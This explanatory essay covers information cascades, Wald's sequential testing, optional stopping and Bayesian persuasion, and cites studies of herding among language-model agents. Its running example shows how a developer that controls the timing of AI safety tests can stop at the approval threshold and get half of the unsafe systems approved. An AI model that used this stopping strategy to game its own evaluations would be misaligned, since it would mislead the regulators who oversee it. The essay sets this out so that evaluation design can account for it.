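# When shared evidence makes one side stop looking: information cascades and testing under opposed interests

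## Shared beliefs and the value of one more test

People who must act on uncertain evidence also have to decide when to stop collecting it. In the 1940s, statisticians worked out how a single person with no stake in the answer should make that decision, and economists later extended their work to groups whose members want different things. A group can stop learning too early for at least two reasons. In an information cascade, people who act in turn all ignore their own evidence and follow earlier actions, so the group stops learning even though nobody has a stake in what the others believe. Learning can also stop because someone who controls the testing gains from what everybody currently believes. That person has reason to stop testing even when further evidence would be free, public and honest. Either problem can arise in committees, courts, and the companies and outside bodies that test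 AI systems.

A developer has built an AI system and wants to release it. An outside evaluator tests the system, and a regulator, the decision-maker, decides whether to allow the release. All three start with a probability of 0.5 that the system is safe. The regulator approves the release if that probability reaches 2/3, the decision threshold, and refuses otherwise. Every test result is public and all three interpret it the same way, so they always share the same belief. *Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023), a study of groups that decide together when to stop testing, calls this the public belief. Treating a system as either safe or unsafe is crude, but it lets a single number represent everything the parties believe.

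### Updating on test results

The belief held before a result arrives is the prior, and the belief held afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 2/3 is odds of 2 to 1. The rule is then one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the result if the system is safe ÷ probability of the result if it is unsafe)

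Suppose a safe system passes a certain kind of test 60% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds of safety by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a fail divides them by the same amount. Three results in a row might go like this:

| Result | Odds of safety | Public belief | Regulator, if testing ended here |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | Refuses |
| Pass | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 | Refuses |
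| Pass | 2.25 to 1 | 0.69 | Approves |
| Fail | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 | Refuses |

With tests of this kind, only the number of passes minus the number of fails affects the belief. The order of the results doesn't affect the final belief, but it does affect the belief along the way. Anyone who can stop testing after the second result could secure an approval that the third would have taken away.

Tests of real AI systems are often much more lopsided. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much a clean record shifts the odds when evaluators try to provoke harmful answers. For a kind of harm that turns up on 1% of prompts, 138 roughly independent prompts without a harmful answer double the odds that the risk is acceptable, and 458 multiply them by ten. The regulator in the example starts at odds of 1 to 1, so 138 clean answers would raise them to 2 to 1, just enough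 to approve. The figures fit a comparison with an acceptable system that does harm half as often. On that comparison, a single harmful answer would halve the odds and cancel all 138 clean ones.

### Why nobody can expect a test to help

Before running a test, the three parties can calculate how each result would change their shared belief. Suppose the public belief that the system is safe is 0.6. The probability that the next test produces a pass is 0.52, the sum of 0.6 × 0.6 (the system is safe and passes) and 0.4 × 0.4 (the system is unsafe and passes). A pass would raise the belief to 0.692. A fail has probability 0.48 and would lower it to 0.5. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.6, the same as the current belief.

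The same holds for any test. Each possible posterior, multiplied by the probability of the result that leads to it, gives the probability that the system is safe and that this result occurs. The sum of these products over all results is the probability that the system is safe, which is the prior. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) give this proof in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* and point out that it applies whether one looks ahead to the next observation or the next hundred billion. Statisticians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. If the parties expect new evidence to raise their belief on average, they should have raised it already.

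A rise and a fall need not be equally likely. Metodiev and colleagues describe an analyst who starts undecided between a fair coin and one of unknown bias. Seeing five heads in a row raises the analyst's probability of bias from 0.5 to 0.84. The next flip has a 0.80 probability of being heads, which would raise the probability of bias by about 0.06, and a 0.20 probability of being tails, which would lower it by about 0.24. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on a discussion site about reasoning, makes the general point that a small chance of strong evidence one way balances a large chance of weak evidence the other way. The red-team test is an extreme case. Starting from 0.5, the next prompt has a 99.25% chance of raising the belief to 0.501 and a 0.75% chance of lowering it to 0.333.

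So neither the developer nor an opponent of the release can expect a test to move the regulator's belief in their favor on average. A test spreads out the beliefs the regulator might end up with but leaves their average unchanged. The spread still matters a lot to anyone who cares about the decision, because the regulator's choice jumps when the belief crosses 2/3 instead of changing gradually with it.

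The argument depends on the parties sharing a prior. Suppose the developer privately put the probability of safety at 0.8 and the regulator put it at 0.5. The developer would then think a pass more likely than the regulator does, and would expect a 60/40 test to raise the regulator's probability to 0.512 on average, a 90/10 test to raise it to 0.692, and a perfect test to raise it to 0.8. Kartik and colleagues (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, proved more generally that people with different priors each expect a more informative test to bring the other closer to their own view.

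People seem to grasp roughly this much without being taught. In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) ran an experiment with about 600 participants on factual statements, such as that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair. In one arm, about 200 participants saw what an earlier group had believed and how accurate a clue that group then received, and predicted the group's average belief afterwards. When their own starting belief was within five percentage points of the group's, participants predicted no systematic shift from a 65%-accurate clue and a shift of only about five points from a 90%-accurate one. When the starting beliefs differed more, they expected the group to move towards their own belief. But they expected hardly more movement from the more accurate clue than from the less accurate one, which departs from the theory.

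### The chance of reaching one belief before another

Testing often ends at a certain belief instead of after a fixed number of results. A rule that says where it ends is a stopping rule. Suppose testing starts at a public belief p and continues until the belief has either climbed to H or fallen to L. Because the average final belief must equal p, the probability q of reaching H first has to satisfy qH + (1 − q)L = p, and therefore

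q = (p − L) / (H − L)

With p = 0.5, H = 2/3 and L = 1/4, the chance of reaching the approval threshold first is 0.25 divided by 0.4167, or 0.6. Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, derive this formula and the corresponding probability for each true state. Here, the belief reaches 2/3 first with probability 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.4 if it is unsafe. The expected belief stays constant, but this does not prevent mistakes about a particular system.

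The formula does not include the accuracy of the tests. Accuracy affects how soon testing ends, but not the odds of ending at H or at L. Brocas and Carrillo explain that a more accurate test produces a misleading result less often, but each misleading result moves the belief further in the wrong direction, and the two effects cancel.

The cancellation is exact only if the belief moves in steps small enough to land on H or L without overshooting. Brocas and Carrillo assume this and call it a strong mathematical abuse, though a mild one when each test provides little information. The 60/40 tests come fairly close. They move the belief past 2/3 to 0.692 or past 1/4 to 0.229, and the chance of approval is 0.585 instead of 0.6. A single perfect test moves the belief to 0 or 1, and the chance of approval is then 0.5.

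In *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information*, Morris and Strack (2019) proved that when beliefs move smoothly, for every distribution of final beliefs whose average equals the starting belief, there is a stopping rule that produces it. Whoever chooses when to stop is in effect choosing that distribution, without altering any results.

### When a disinterested decision-maker stops

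Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered the problem of when to stop testing as wartime analysts at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, and the statistician Abraham Wald solved it. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, soon treated a general version, with several possible actions and costs for acting wrongly and for taking another sample. Wald's decision-maker wants only to get the answer right without excessive testing, and at every point can accept the claim, reject it, or run one more test.

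A test is worth paying for only if it could change what the decision-maker does, either directly or by leading to later tests that could. From a belief of 0.5, one 60/40 test is worth nothing on its own, since the regulator refuses at both 0.4 and 0.6. It has value only because a second pass might follow. When the decision-maker is nearly certain, a test is unlikely to reverse the decision and costs more than it is expected to save. Evidence is worth most at intermediate beliefs, where the risk of a mistake is large. The best rule therefore has two stopping beliefs, and the decision-maker keeps testing until belief falls to the lower one and they reject, or rises to the higher one and they accept. Money already spent on tests does not affect either stopping belief.

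QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, a lecture from an open teaching project in economics, computes these beliefs, and one of its cases fits the running example. Suppose approving an unsafe system carries a loss of 50, refusing a safe one carries a loss of 25, and each test costs 1.25. A regulator who had to decide at once would approve if its belief that the system is safe were 2/3 or higher, because the two expected losses are equal at 2/3. A regulator who can buy more tests approves only when that belief reaches 0.899 and refuses only when it falls to 0.302. At 2/3, approval carries an expected loss of nearly 17, so it is worth spending 1.25 for the chance to reduce it. The regulator can therefore be brought to approve at a belief well below the one at which it would choose to stop testing and approve.

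As tests get more expensive, the two stopping beliefs move closer together. In the lecture's symmetric case, where either mistake loses 25 and each test has a price of 1.25, testing continues while the belief is between 0.256 and 0.794, and takes 3.34 tests on average from a starting belief of 0.5. Doubling the price to 2.5 cuts that average to 1.49. Above a price of about 4.24, no test is worth buying at any belief, and the decision-maker acts on the prior. In the symmetric case, a calculation that assumes each test moves the belief only slightly predicts that the decision-maker will wrongly reject a true claim 28% of the time, but simulation gives 9.5%. The simulated rate is lower because a single bad result can push the belief far below the lower cutoff, so rejections rest on stronger evidence than the rule requires.

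Evaluators now use rules of this family to test AI systems. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate language models more efficiently, describes methods that check after each batch of questions whether more testing is needed and concentrate effort where it can still change the result. Comparing two models of nearly equal ability may still require almost the whole benchmark. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes rules that end testing when a belief crosses a decision boundary, as Wald's does, from rules that end it when the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough for its purpose. A precision rule can end testing whether the score is disappointing or flattering, so long as the estimate is precise enough.

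### Cost, advantage and concealment

To an onlooker, testing that has ended for quite different reasons can look the same: some results came in, and then no more did.

Wald's decision-maker stops because the expense or delay of another test outweighs the value of its result. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, models two firms that can each investigate a risky technology before adopting it, where the first to adopt earns more. Even if investigation is free, there is an equilibrium in which both firms act immediately without investigating, because time spent learning gives the rival a chance to move first. If tests were free and instant, a disinterested regulator would have no such reason to stop and would keep testing until the answer was almost certain.

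When the public belief is 0.69, the regulator already approves, and one failed test would lower the belief to 0.6 and lose the approval. A developer may therefore stop testing at that point, however cheap the tests are. Morris and Strack note that the same mathematics covers this interested party and Wald's disinterested one; only the payoffs differ.

Hiding results is different from choosing not to run another test. A developer who ran five tests in private and published only the three passes knows more than the regulator, so the two no longer share a belief, and a regulator who suspects this can infer something from the missing results. Choosing not to run a test reveals nothing, because the developer doesn't know the result either. Brocas and Carrillo base their whole analysis on this difference. If all the results are public and the developer stops testing when the shared belief is 0.69,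 the regulator has no reason to change that belief.

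## How learning stops when nobody has a stake in what others believe

The developer who stops testing at a belief of 0.69 has an approval to lose, but learning can also stop when nobody has a stake in what others believe, as in an information cascade. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of how this happens among people who can see others' choices but not the information behind them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey that the *Journal of Economic Literature* published in 2024, explains the model and reviews three decades of work on it.

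### A cascade, person by person

Ann, Bob, Carol and a long line of others decide one after another whether to adopt a new product, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has one free private signal about the product, and the signal is right 70% of the time. They see all earlier choices but none of the earlier signals. Each wants only to adopt a good product and reject a bad one, and follows their own signal if the evidence is evenly balanced.

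Ann has only her own signal, so she follows it, and her choice reveals it to everyone. Suppose she adopts. If Bob's signal is also good, he adopts. If his signal is bad, it cancels Ann's, his belief returns to 0.5, and he follows his own signal and rejects. So Bob's choice also reveals his signal.

If Bob adopted, Carol knows that he and Ann both got good signals. Each good signal multiplies the odds that the product is good by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so the public belief is now 0.845, or odds of 5.44 to 1. If Carol got a bad signal, the odds would fall only to 2.33 to 1, and she would still adopt. Since she adopts whatever her signal is, Dan, who comes next, learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as Carol, so he adopts too, as does everyone after him. Two rejections at the start would set off a cascade of rejections in the same way. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their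 signals cancel and Carol is in the position Ann was in.

A lead of two actions therefore starts a cascade. To find how often it is the wrong one, take people in pairs. Both members of a pair have misleading signals with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both have correct ones with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Otherwise they disagree, and the next pair starts afresh. Only pairs that agree matter, so

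chance of a wrong cascade = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.155

On average, fewer than four people act before a cascade begins, and the chance that ten people act without starting one is about 1.3%. Once a cascade begins, the public belief stops changing no matter how many more people act, so a thousand adoptions in a row are no better evidence than the first two. A person acting alone is wrong 30% of the time, whereas a majority of 21 pooled signals is wrong 2.6% of the time.

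The result depends on what people do when the evidence is balanced. In the survey's main version, Bob tosses a coin when his signal conflicts with Ann's choice, so he sometimes copies her against his own signal. Carol can't tell when he has done this, and joins a cascade that may rest on one signal instead of two. The survey's formula then puts the chance of a wrong cascade at 24.7%. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that later people do better if Bob slightly overrates his own signal, because then he never tosses the coin.

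Cascades are also easy to break. If everybody sees one new public signal against the product after the two adoptions, and it is as accurate as a private one, the public belief falls from 0.845 to 0.7. The next person with a bad signal then rejects, and choices reveal signals again. But public information can do harm if it comes first. An announcement that is right 71% of the time, made before Ann acts, is slightly stronger than any single private signal. Ann and everyone after her follow it whatever their own signals are, so the whole line is wrong 29% of the time instead of 15.5%.

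Who goes first matters for the same reason. According to the Talmud, judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept junior judges from following their elders. Bikhchandani and colleagues also cite transplant patients who turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them.

The fragility depends on people understanding how little a long run of identical choices proves. The survey describes models in which people instead treat each earlier choice as an independent judgment. Their confidence then grows with the length of the run, and they can become certain of something false.

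### Planted actors

Because the signals are hidden, someone with an interest in the outcome can plant people in the line who pretend to have good signals. Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, add fake buyers who always adopt. Everyone knows what share of the buyers are fake, but not which ones.

If the product is bad and each buyer's signal is right 70% of the time, the seller has a 15.5% chance of getting a cascade of adoptions when there are no fake buyers. With very few fake buyers, the paper's formula gives 13.8%. The chance falls because only an adoption might be fake, so an adoption counts for slightly less than a rejection. After one of each, the evidence is slightly against the product, so one more rejection is enough to start a cascade of rejections, while a cascade of adoptions takes two more adoptions.

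Honest sellers lose more. By the same formula, the chance that a good product sets off a cascade of adoptions falls from 84.5% to 75%, even though hardly any buyers are fake.

As the share of fake buyers grows, the chance that a bad product sets off a cascade of adoptions rises, though not steadily. It reaches about 36.5% when a little under a third of the line is fake. Just past that share, it takes three adoptions in a row to persuade the next person instead of two, so the chance drops abruptly to about 21.5%. Poojary and Berry find a series of such drops, which get smaller as the share rises.

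All this assumes that people know how common fake buyers are and allow for them exactly. If fake buyers made up 31% of the line and nobody suspected it, the first cascade to form around a bad product would favor adoption about 54% of the time. In this model, suspicion protects buyers but somewhat hurts good products.

In *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents*, Han (2024) adds fake rejecters to the fake buyers. For most shares of fake buyers, more fake rejecters make a cascade towards a bad product less likely, and the abrupt drops become smaller. Han interprets this as one kind of fake agent compensating for the other. However, the simulations cover only bad products, for which fake rejecters push people towards the truth.

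### A small price on signals

So far every signal has been free. Suppose instead that people must pay for one, and that a correct decision is worth $100 and a wrong one nothing. A signal raises Ann's chance of being right from 50% to 70%, so she will pay up to $20 for it.

Bob sees what Ann did and can be right 70% of the time by copying her. If he bought a signal and it agreed with her choice, he would still copy her. If it disagreed, his belief would be 0.5 and he would have no reason to prefer either action. The signal can't improve his decision, so he won't pay anything for it. Carol knows that Bob bought no signal, so his choice adds no information to Ann's and Carol is in the same position he was. Everyone after Ann copies her, so they are all wrong whenever she is, which is 30% of the time.

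A single signal is worthless to Bob, just as a single 60/40 test was to the regulator. Two signals together would be worth $8.40 to him, because both might contradict Ann and change his mind. When he can buy only one signal, he doesn't buy it.

Groups can even be less accurate than their members would be alone. Suppose everyone gets the same report of Ann's choice, and the report is wrong 5% of the time. Someone who relies on it is right 68% of the time. A signal would now be worth $2 to Bob, so he still doesn't buy one at $5, and neither does anyone after him. They are all less accurate than a person who had never heard of Ann and bought a signal, but they are better off because they saved $5. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that such free-riding could help explain why groups sometimes make disastrous decisions. In such a group, the few who go against the majority are, on average, better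 informed than those who follow it, which is the reverse of the standard model.

### When learning continues to the truth

If signals are free and people have only a few actions to choose from, whether learning stops depends on how strong a signal can be. A 70% signal never multiplies the odds by more than 2.33, so once the public odds are above 2.33 to 1, no private signal can outweigh them. Bikhchandani and colleagues report a 2000 result by Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen that the group is certain to reach the truth only if arbitrarily strong signals sometimes occur. The next person then always has some chance of seeing a signal strong enough to make them break with the crowd. Reaching the truth may still take a very long time, and an observer might not be able to tell such slow learning from learning that has stopped.

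Giving people more options can reveal more of what they know. If they report their exact beliefs, each report reveals the signal behind it. But adding only a few options can make learning worse. Suppose people can place a full order, a half-sized order or no order, and their loss is the square of the distance from the right order. With a 70% signal, Ann's expected loss is 0.3 if she follows it and 0.25 if she places the half-sized order. So she and everyone else place the half-sized order whatever their signals are, and nobody's signal ever becomes known.

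In Banerjee's model, people can settle on a wrong answer even with unlimited options. Each person guesses a number between 0 and 1, and only an exact match earns a reward. An earlier guess might be exactly right, and changing it even slightly would lose that chance, so people copy it exactly.

Ali (2018), in *Herding with costly information*, studies people who must pay for signals, which some can get more cheaply than others. He proves that a group is sure to reach the right answer only if, at every belief short of certainty, there is some chance that the next person will acquire information that could overturn it. If every change in belief changes the best action, as when people forecast a probability, even weak signals are enough, as long as there are always some people who can get them at almost no cost. If people choose between adopting and rejecting, those nearly free signals must also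 be strong enough to overturn any belief short of certainty.

If every signal has some minimum price, both conditions fail. Suppose each signal costs at least $1 in the same $100 decision. Once the public belief is above 0.99, a person who follows the majority expects to lose less than $1 through error, so even a perfect test isn't worth buying. Learning stops by that point, and sooner if the tests are weaker. Rare, very strong signals don't help, since nobody is looking for them. According to the survey, several other models lead to the same conclusion, and real groups probably don't escape it, since gathering and processing information nearly always takes some money or effort.

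### Experiments with people

The model assumes that people correctly weigh others' choices against their own evidence. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested this assumption. Each participant privately saw a draw from one of two urns, without knowing which one. Participants then announced their guesses in turn and earned money if they were right. When the early announcements matched, later participants had good reason to follow them regardless of their own draws. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early announcements favored one urn.

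People still follow others less than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments of this kind. To earn the most, participants should have gone against their own signal whenever it was more likely wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most decisions were mistakes, and Weizsäcker estimates that participants earned 53% of what they could have earned, barely more than they would have by choosing at random.

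In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on this study, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object that Weizsäcker estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it and told the participants what it was. Ziegelmeyer and coauthors argue that estimating it could make sensible behavior look like a mistake.

People this stubborn lose money but help whoever comes after them. In the example with 70% signals, Carol faces odds of 2.33 to 1 that her bad signal is wrong, just enough for the average participant to act against it. With 60% signals, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, and the average participant would follow the signal. If everyone with a 70% signal followed it until one action had a lead of three instead of two, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 15.5% to 7.3%.

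### Tests with language models

The largest recent test of herding among language models copies a music experiment rather than the urn experiment. In the 2006 Music Lab study, people downloaded unfamiliar songs in separate online markets, some of which showed how often others had downloaded each song. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues ran a version with 13 language models and 168,480 simulated users in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). Each user saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one world per model, users saw nothing of each other's choices. In eight others they saw how many recommendations each song had so far, and in another eight the list was also ranked by that number.

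Popularity pulled every model's recommendations away from what its users chose independently. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the average shift was about nine times the human shift when users saw only the counts, and four times when the list was ranked. For all 13 models, the first 30 users' recommendations in the ranked worlds predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. Human markets tended to become less distorted over time, with the second half of the downloads matching the songs' independent appeal better than the first half in 15 of 16 markets. Among the models, this match improved in some cases and worsened in others, and the average change in the ranked worlds was close to zero.

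More capable models herded less. In the ranked worlds, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and the size of its shift was −0.85. GPT-5's shift was close to the human figure, while the small model Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks like this one to decline further as models improve, but think that harder tasks and social pressure could bring it back.

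The comparison with people is rough because the human participants listened to songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. The songs also had no correct rating, so the experiment can't show how often the herd settled on a wrong answer, as a cascade can. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) has a design closer to the urn experiments. In its legal task, a model acting as a defense lawyer gets a clue that is 55% accurate, then sees the verdicts of one to three experts who are each 55% accurate. Two experts who agree should outweigh the model's own clue, so following them is sensible.

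A position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), reports the opposite relation between capability and herding. In its tests, models judged applications one after another and could read what earlier models had written. Those with at least 70 billion parameters agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors. The paper attributes this to larger models writing more authoritative justifications, which later models are less likely to reject. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since Hashemi and colleagues' users saw only numbers, not arguments. The failure to correct errors is stronger evidence of a cascade than the high agreement is. If the models read the same application, they might have agreed without seeing each other's answers.

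Some studies use "cascade" differently. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to mean the spread of a post among simulated accounts that see how many of their contacts have shared it. It shows that measurements of a single agent's responses can predict how far a post will spread, which is a different question from whether agents ignore their own evidence.

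### What sharing the evidence cures

A standard cascade needs visible actions and hidden evidence. Carol and everyone after her still have signals, but their choices don't reveal them. If each person published their signal along with their choice, the evidence would keep growing and the group would almost surely settle on the right action. Hiding the early actions also helps. If the first 21 people decided without seeing each other's choices, those choices would reveal 21 signals to everyone after them, but each of the 21 would have a 30% chance of being wrong.

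Sharing helps less when signals are expensive. Ali compares people who act for themselves with a planner who sees every signal and also cares about later decisions. When signals are free but limited in strength, the planner learns the truth, but the individuals may not. If every signal costs at least some minimum amount, even the planner stops gathering them before it is certain.

Sharing information doesn't help when an interested party stops the tests. Every result is already public when the developer stops, so there are no hidden signals left to pool, and the regulator still lacks the results of the tests that nobody ran.

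### Options that nobody tries again

A person can also stop gathering evidence about an option because it looks bad. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. People return to what has worked for them and avoid what hasn't, so they discover when they have overrated an option but not when they have underrated one. Denrell and March show that this biases people against risky and new options in particular, since those are more likely to look worse at first than they really are.

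Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that trying an option less often after poor results is enough to bias beliefs about it, even if people never avoid it altogether. In his example, an option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. Although the learner weights all the payoffs equally, the final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time.

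This happens because later tries dilute a good start more than a bad one. Suppose the first two payoffs average +1. Ten more tries, each with an expected payoff of zero, bring the expected overall average down to about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single further try brings it up only to −0.67. The bias shrinks as the number of tries grows, but it can be large when there are few.

In belief-driven sampling, a learner's current beliefs determine how much more evidence they collect. Using Bayes' rule only partly corrects the bias this creates. Denrell proves that the average belief of Bayesian learners still equals their prior expectation. But when payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, and learners sample an option more the better it looks, most of them end up rating it below their prior expectation. A minority who rate it well above that expectation balance out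 the average.

Pooling evidence doesn't reliably solve the problem, because everyone may then avoid the same option. Denrell gives the example of online reviews. If customers avoid products with poor reviews, and only buyers write reviews, an undeserved bad rating lasts longer than an undeserved good one. The simulated listeners in Hashemi and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem, because they could only recommend songs they had first picked from the list. When they could pick 12 songs instead of four, popularity distorted their recommendations less.

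Denrell and March found that people who adapt more slowly, or remember past results less reliably, are more willing to try risky and new options. But they also stay longer with options that really are bad.

The bias reverses if people sample more when an option looks bad than when it looks good. In Denrell's model, most Bayesian learners then overestimate the option, although their average belief is still correct. A developer who runs more tests after disappointing results and stops after good ones samples in much the same way.

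## One interested party controls the testing

A developer who wants approval regardless of the truth does best to keep testing after bad results and stop after good ones. Brocas and Carrillo showed this in *Influence through ignorance* (*RAND Journal of Economics*, 2007).

In their model, an advocate controls the flow of evidence and a decision-maker acts on it. The advocate wants one particular decision whatever the truth is. Tests cost nothing and take no time, and the two can't make a contract about how much testing to do. Everybody sees every result, and the advocate can't fake one. It has only one kind of test, so its only choice after each result is whether to run another test or let the decision-maker decide.

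Brocas and Carrillo had in mind people such as a committee chair, who can ask for one more reference letter or call the vote, and a president who can choose when to hold an election. A newspaper is in a similar position when it decides whether to keep a reporter abroad or bring them home.

### The developer's rule

In the running example, the public belief that the system is safe starts at 0.5, and the regulator approves if that belief reaches 2/3. The regulator's default, the action it takes if no further evidence arrives, is therefore to refuse.

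Once the belief reaches 2/3, the developer stops testing, because more tests could only lose it the approval. Below 2/3, the regulator refuses approval. This is already the developer's worst outcome, so it loses nothing from more failures, and enough passes would win approval. The developer therefore keeps testing however low the belief falls.

This rule has an upper stopping belief but no lower one. The formula given earlier for the chance of reaching one belief before another shows how much the developer gains from persistence:

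| Belief at which the developer gives up | Approval rate, safe systems | Approval rate, unsafe systems | Approval rate, all systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.10 | 94% | 47% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 49.7% | 74.6% |
| Never | 100% | 50% | 75% |

A developer who never stops testing wins approval three times out of four, although only half of all systems are safe. Every safe system is eventually approved, and so are half of the unsafe ones. For the rest, the belief that the system is safe falls towards zero until approval is practically impossible.

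Counting systems gives the general formula. Of 100 systems, 50 are safe, and the regulator approves all of them. It approves at a belief of exactly 2/3, so the safe systems it approves must outnumber the unsafe ones by 2 to 1, which makes 25 unsafe approvals. For a starting belief p and a decision threshold a that is higher than p,

share of unsafe systems approved = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)/a

The share of unsafe systems that the regulator approves equals the starting odds of safety divided by the odds at the threshold. With a starting belief of 0.5, the regulator would approve a quarter of unsafe systems at a threshold of 0.8 and a ninth at a threshold of 0.9. If the starting belief is already above the threshold, the developer runs no tests and the regulator approves every unsafe system.

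### An accurate belief that does the regulator no good

The regulator knows exactly what the developer is doing and still has no reason to distrust the belief of 2/3, because 50 of the 75 systems it approves are safe.

Statisticians call this way of collecting data optional stopping. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2020) describes a simulation of 40,000 experiments by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. Each experiment stopped when the odds reached at least 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. Among experiments that stopped at the same odds, the two hypotheses had generated the data in about that ratio. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) proves that this holds in a very general setting.

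It holds because the decision to stop depends only on results that everybody has seen. The stopping rule changes how likely each record of results is, but by the same factor for safe and unsafe systems, so the factor cancels when the regulator compares the two. Conventional significance tests lack this protection, so an analyst who uses one must allow for the stopping rule. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, a paper on statistical practice, calls failing to do so "really no better than making up data".

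The regulator also learns nothing from the developer's decision to stop, since both sides have seen the same results. This would change if the developer knew more about the system than the tests had shown. If its engineers had private doubts, the developer might stop because of them, so the regulator would have reason to lower its belief.

The regulator also needs a sound starting belief. De Heide and Grünwald warn that the guarantee can fail when analysts choose a prior for convenience. Suppose only 30 of every 100 systems are safe, but the regulator starts from 0.5 for lack of a better figure. Under the developer's rule, the regulator approves all 30 safe systems and half of the 70 unsafe ones, so fewer than half of the approved systems are safe. A wrong prior causes errors under other testing rules too, but a developer who stops exactly at the threshold leaves no margin for such a mistake.

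Even with the right prior, the regulator gains nothing from the tests. Suppose again that it loses 50 by approving an unsafe system and 25 by refusing a safe one. With no tests, the regulator would refuse all 100 systems and lose 25 on each of the 50 safe ones, or 1,250 in total. When the developer controls the testing, the regulator approves 25 unsafe systems and loses 50 on each, which is also 1,250. If the regulator controlled the same free tests, it would lose almost nothing.

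The two totals are equal because the developer stops at the belief where approving and refusing are equally good for the regulator. Each approval is therefore worth no more to the regulator than the refusal it would have issued anyway. If following the tests takes any time or money, the regulator does better to ignore them and decide at once. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020), a study of persuasion over time, makes this point about advocates who stop exactly at the threshold. If the decision-maker can act at any moment and loses anything by waiting, it won't listen, and persuasion fails completely.

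### How the shape of the payoff decides

The developer stops because of how its payoff changes with the public belief. Suppose the belief is 0.6 and a developer is considering one more 60/40 test, which would move it to 0.692 or 0.5. Three developers whose income depends on the belief in different ways would judge the test differently:

| Payoff at belief b | Payoff now | Expected payoff after one test |
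|---|---|---|
| b | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| b squared | 0.360 | 0.369 |
| Square root of b | 0.775 | 0.772 |

The first developer's payoff is a straight line, so the possible gain and loss from the test cancel and it is indifferent. The second developer's payoff curves upward, so it gains more from a rise in belief than it loses from an equal fall, and it wants the test. The third developer's payoff curves downward, so it avoids the test. In general, an advocate seeks information where its payoff curves upward in the public belief, avoids it where the payoff curves downward, and is indifferent where the payoff is straight.

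In the running example, the advocate's payoff is zero at beliefs below 2/3 and the full value of approval from 2/3 upward. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a graphical method that works for a payoff of any shape. The method starts with a graph of the payoff against the belief. If testing can end at either of two beliefs, the expected payoff is the height, at the starting belief, of the straight line between their two points on the graph. The advocate looks for the line that is highest at the starting belief. Here that line runs from zero at a belief of 0 to the full value at 2/3, and at the starting belief of 0.5 its height is 75% of the full value, as before. If the starting belief is already 2/3 or higher, no line rises above the payoff itself, so the advocate gains nothing from testing.

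Steps like this arise whenever the decision-maker has only a few options. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an advocate can gain from controlling the information if there is some evidence the advocate would want to share and the decision-maker clearly prefers the present choice to the alternatives, so that a slight change in belief wouldn't change the decision. They add that the gain may become arbitrarily small as the number of options grows.

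Brocas and Carrillo give the example of a chair who wants to hire a candidate regardless of quality. If the chance of a favorable vote rises in a straight line with the quality that the discussion reveals, the chair gains nothing by controlling the discussion. The chair does gain if the committee is certain to agree above some level of quality.

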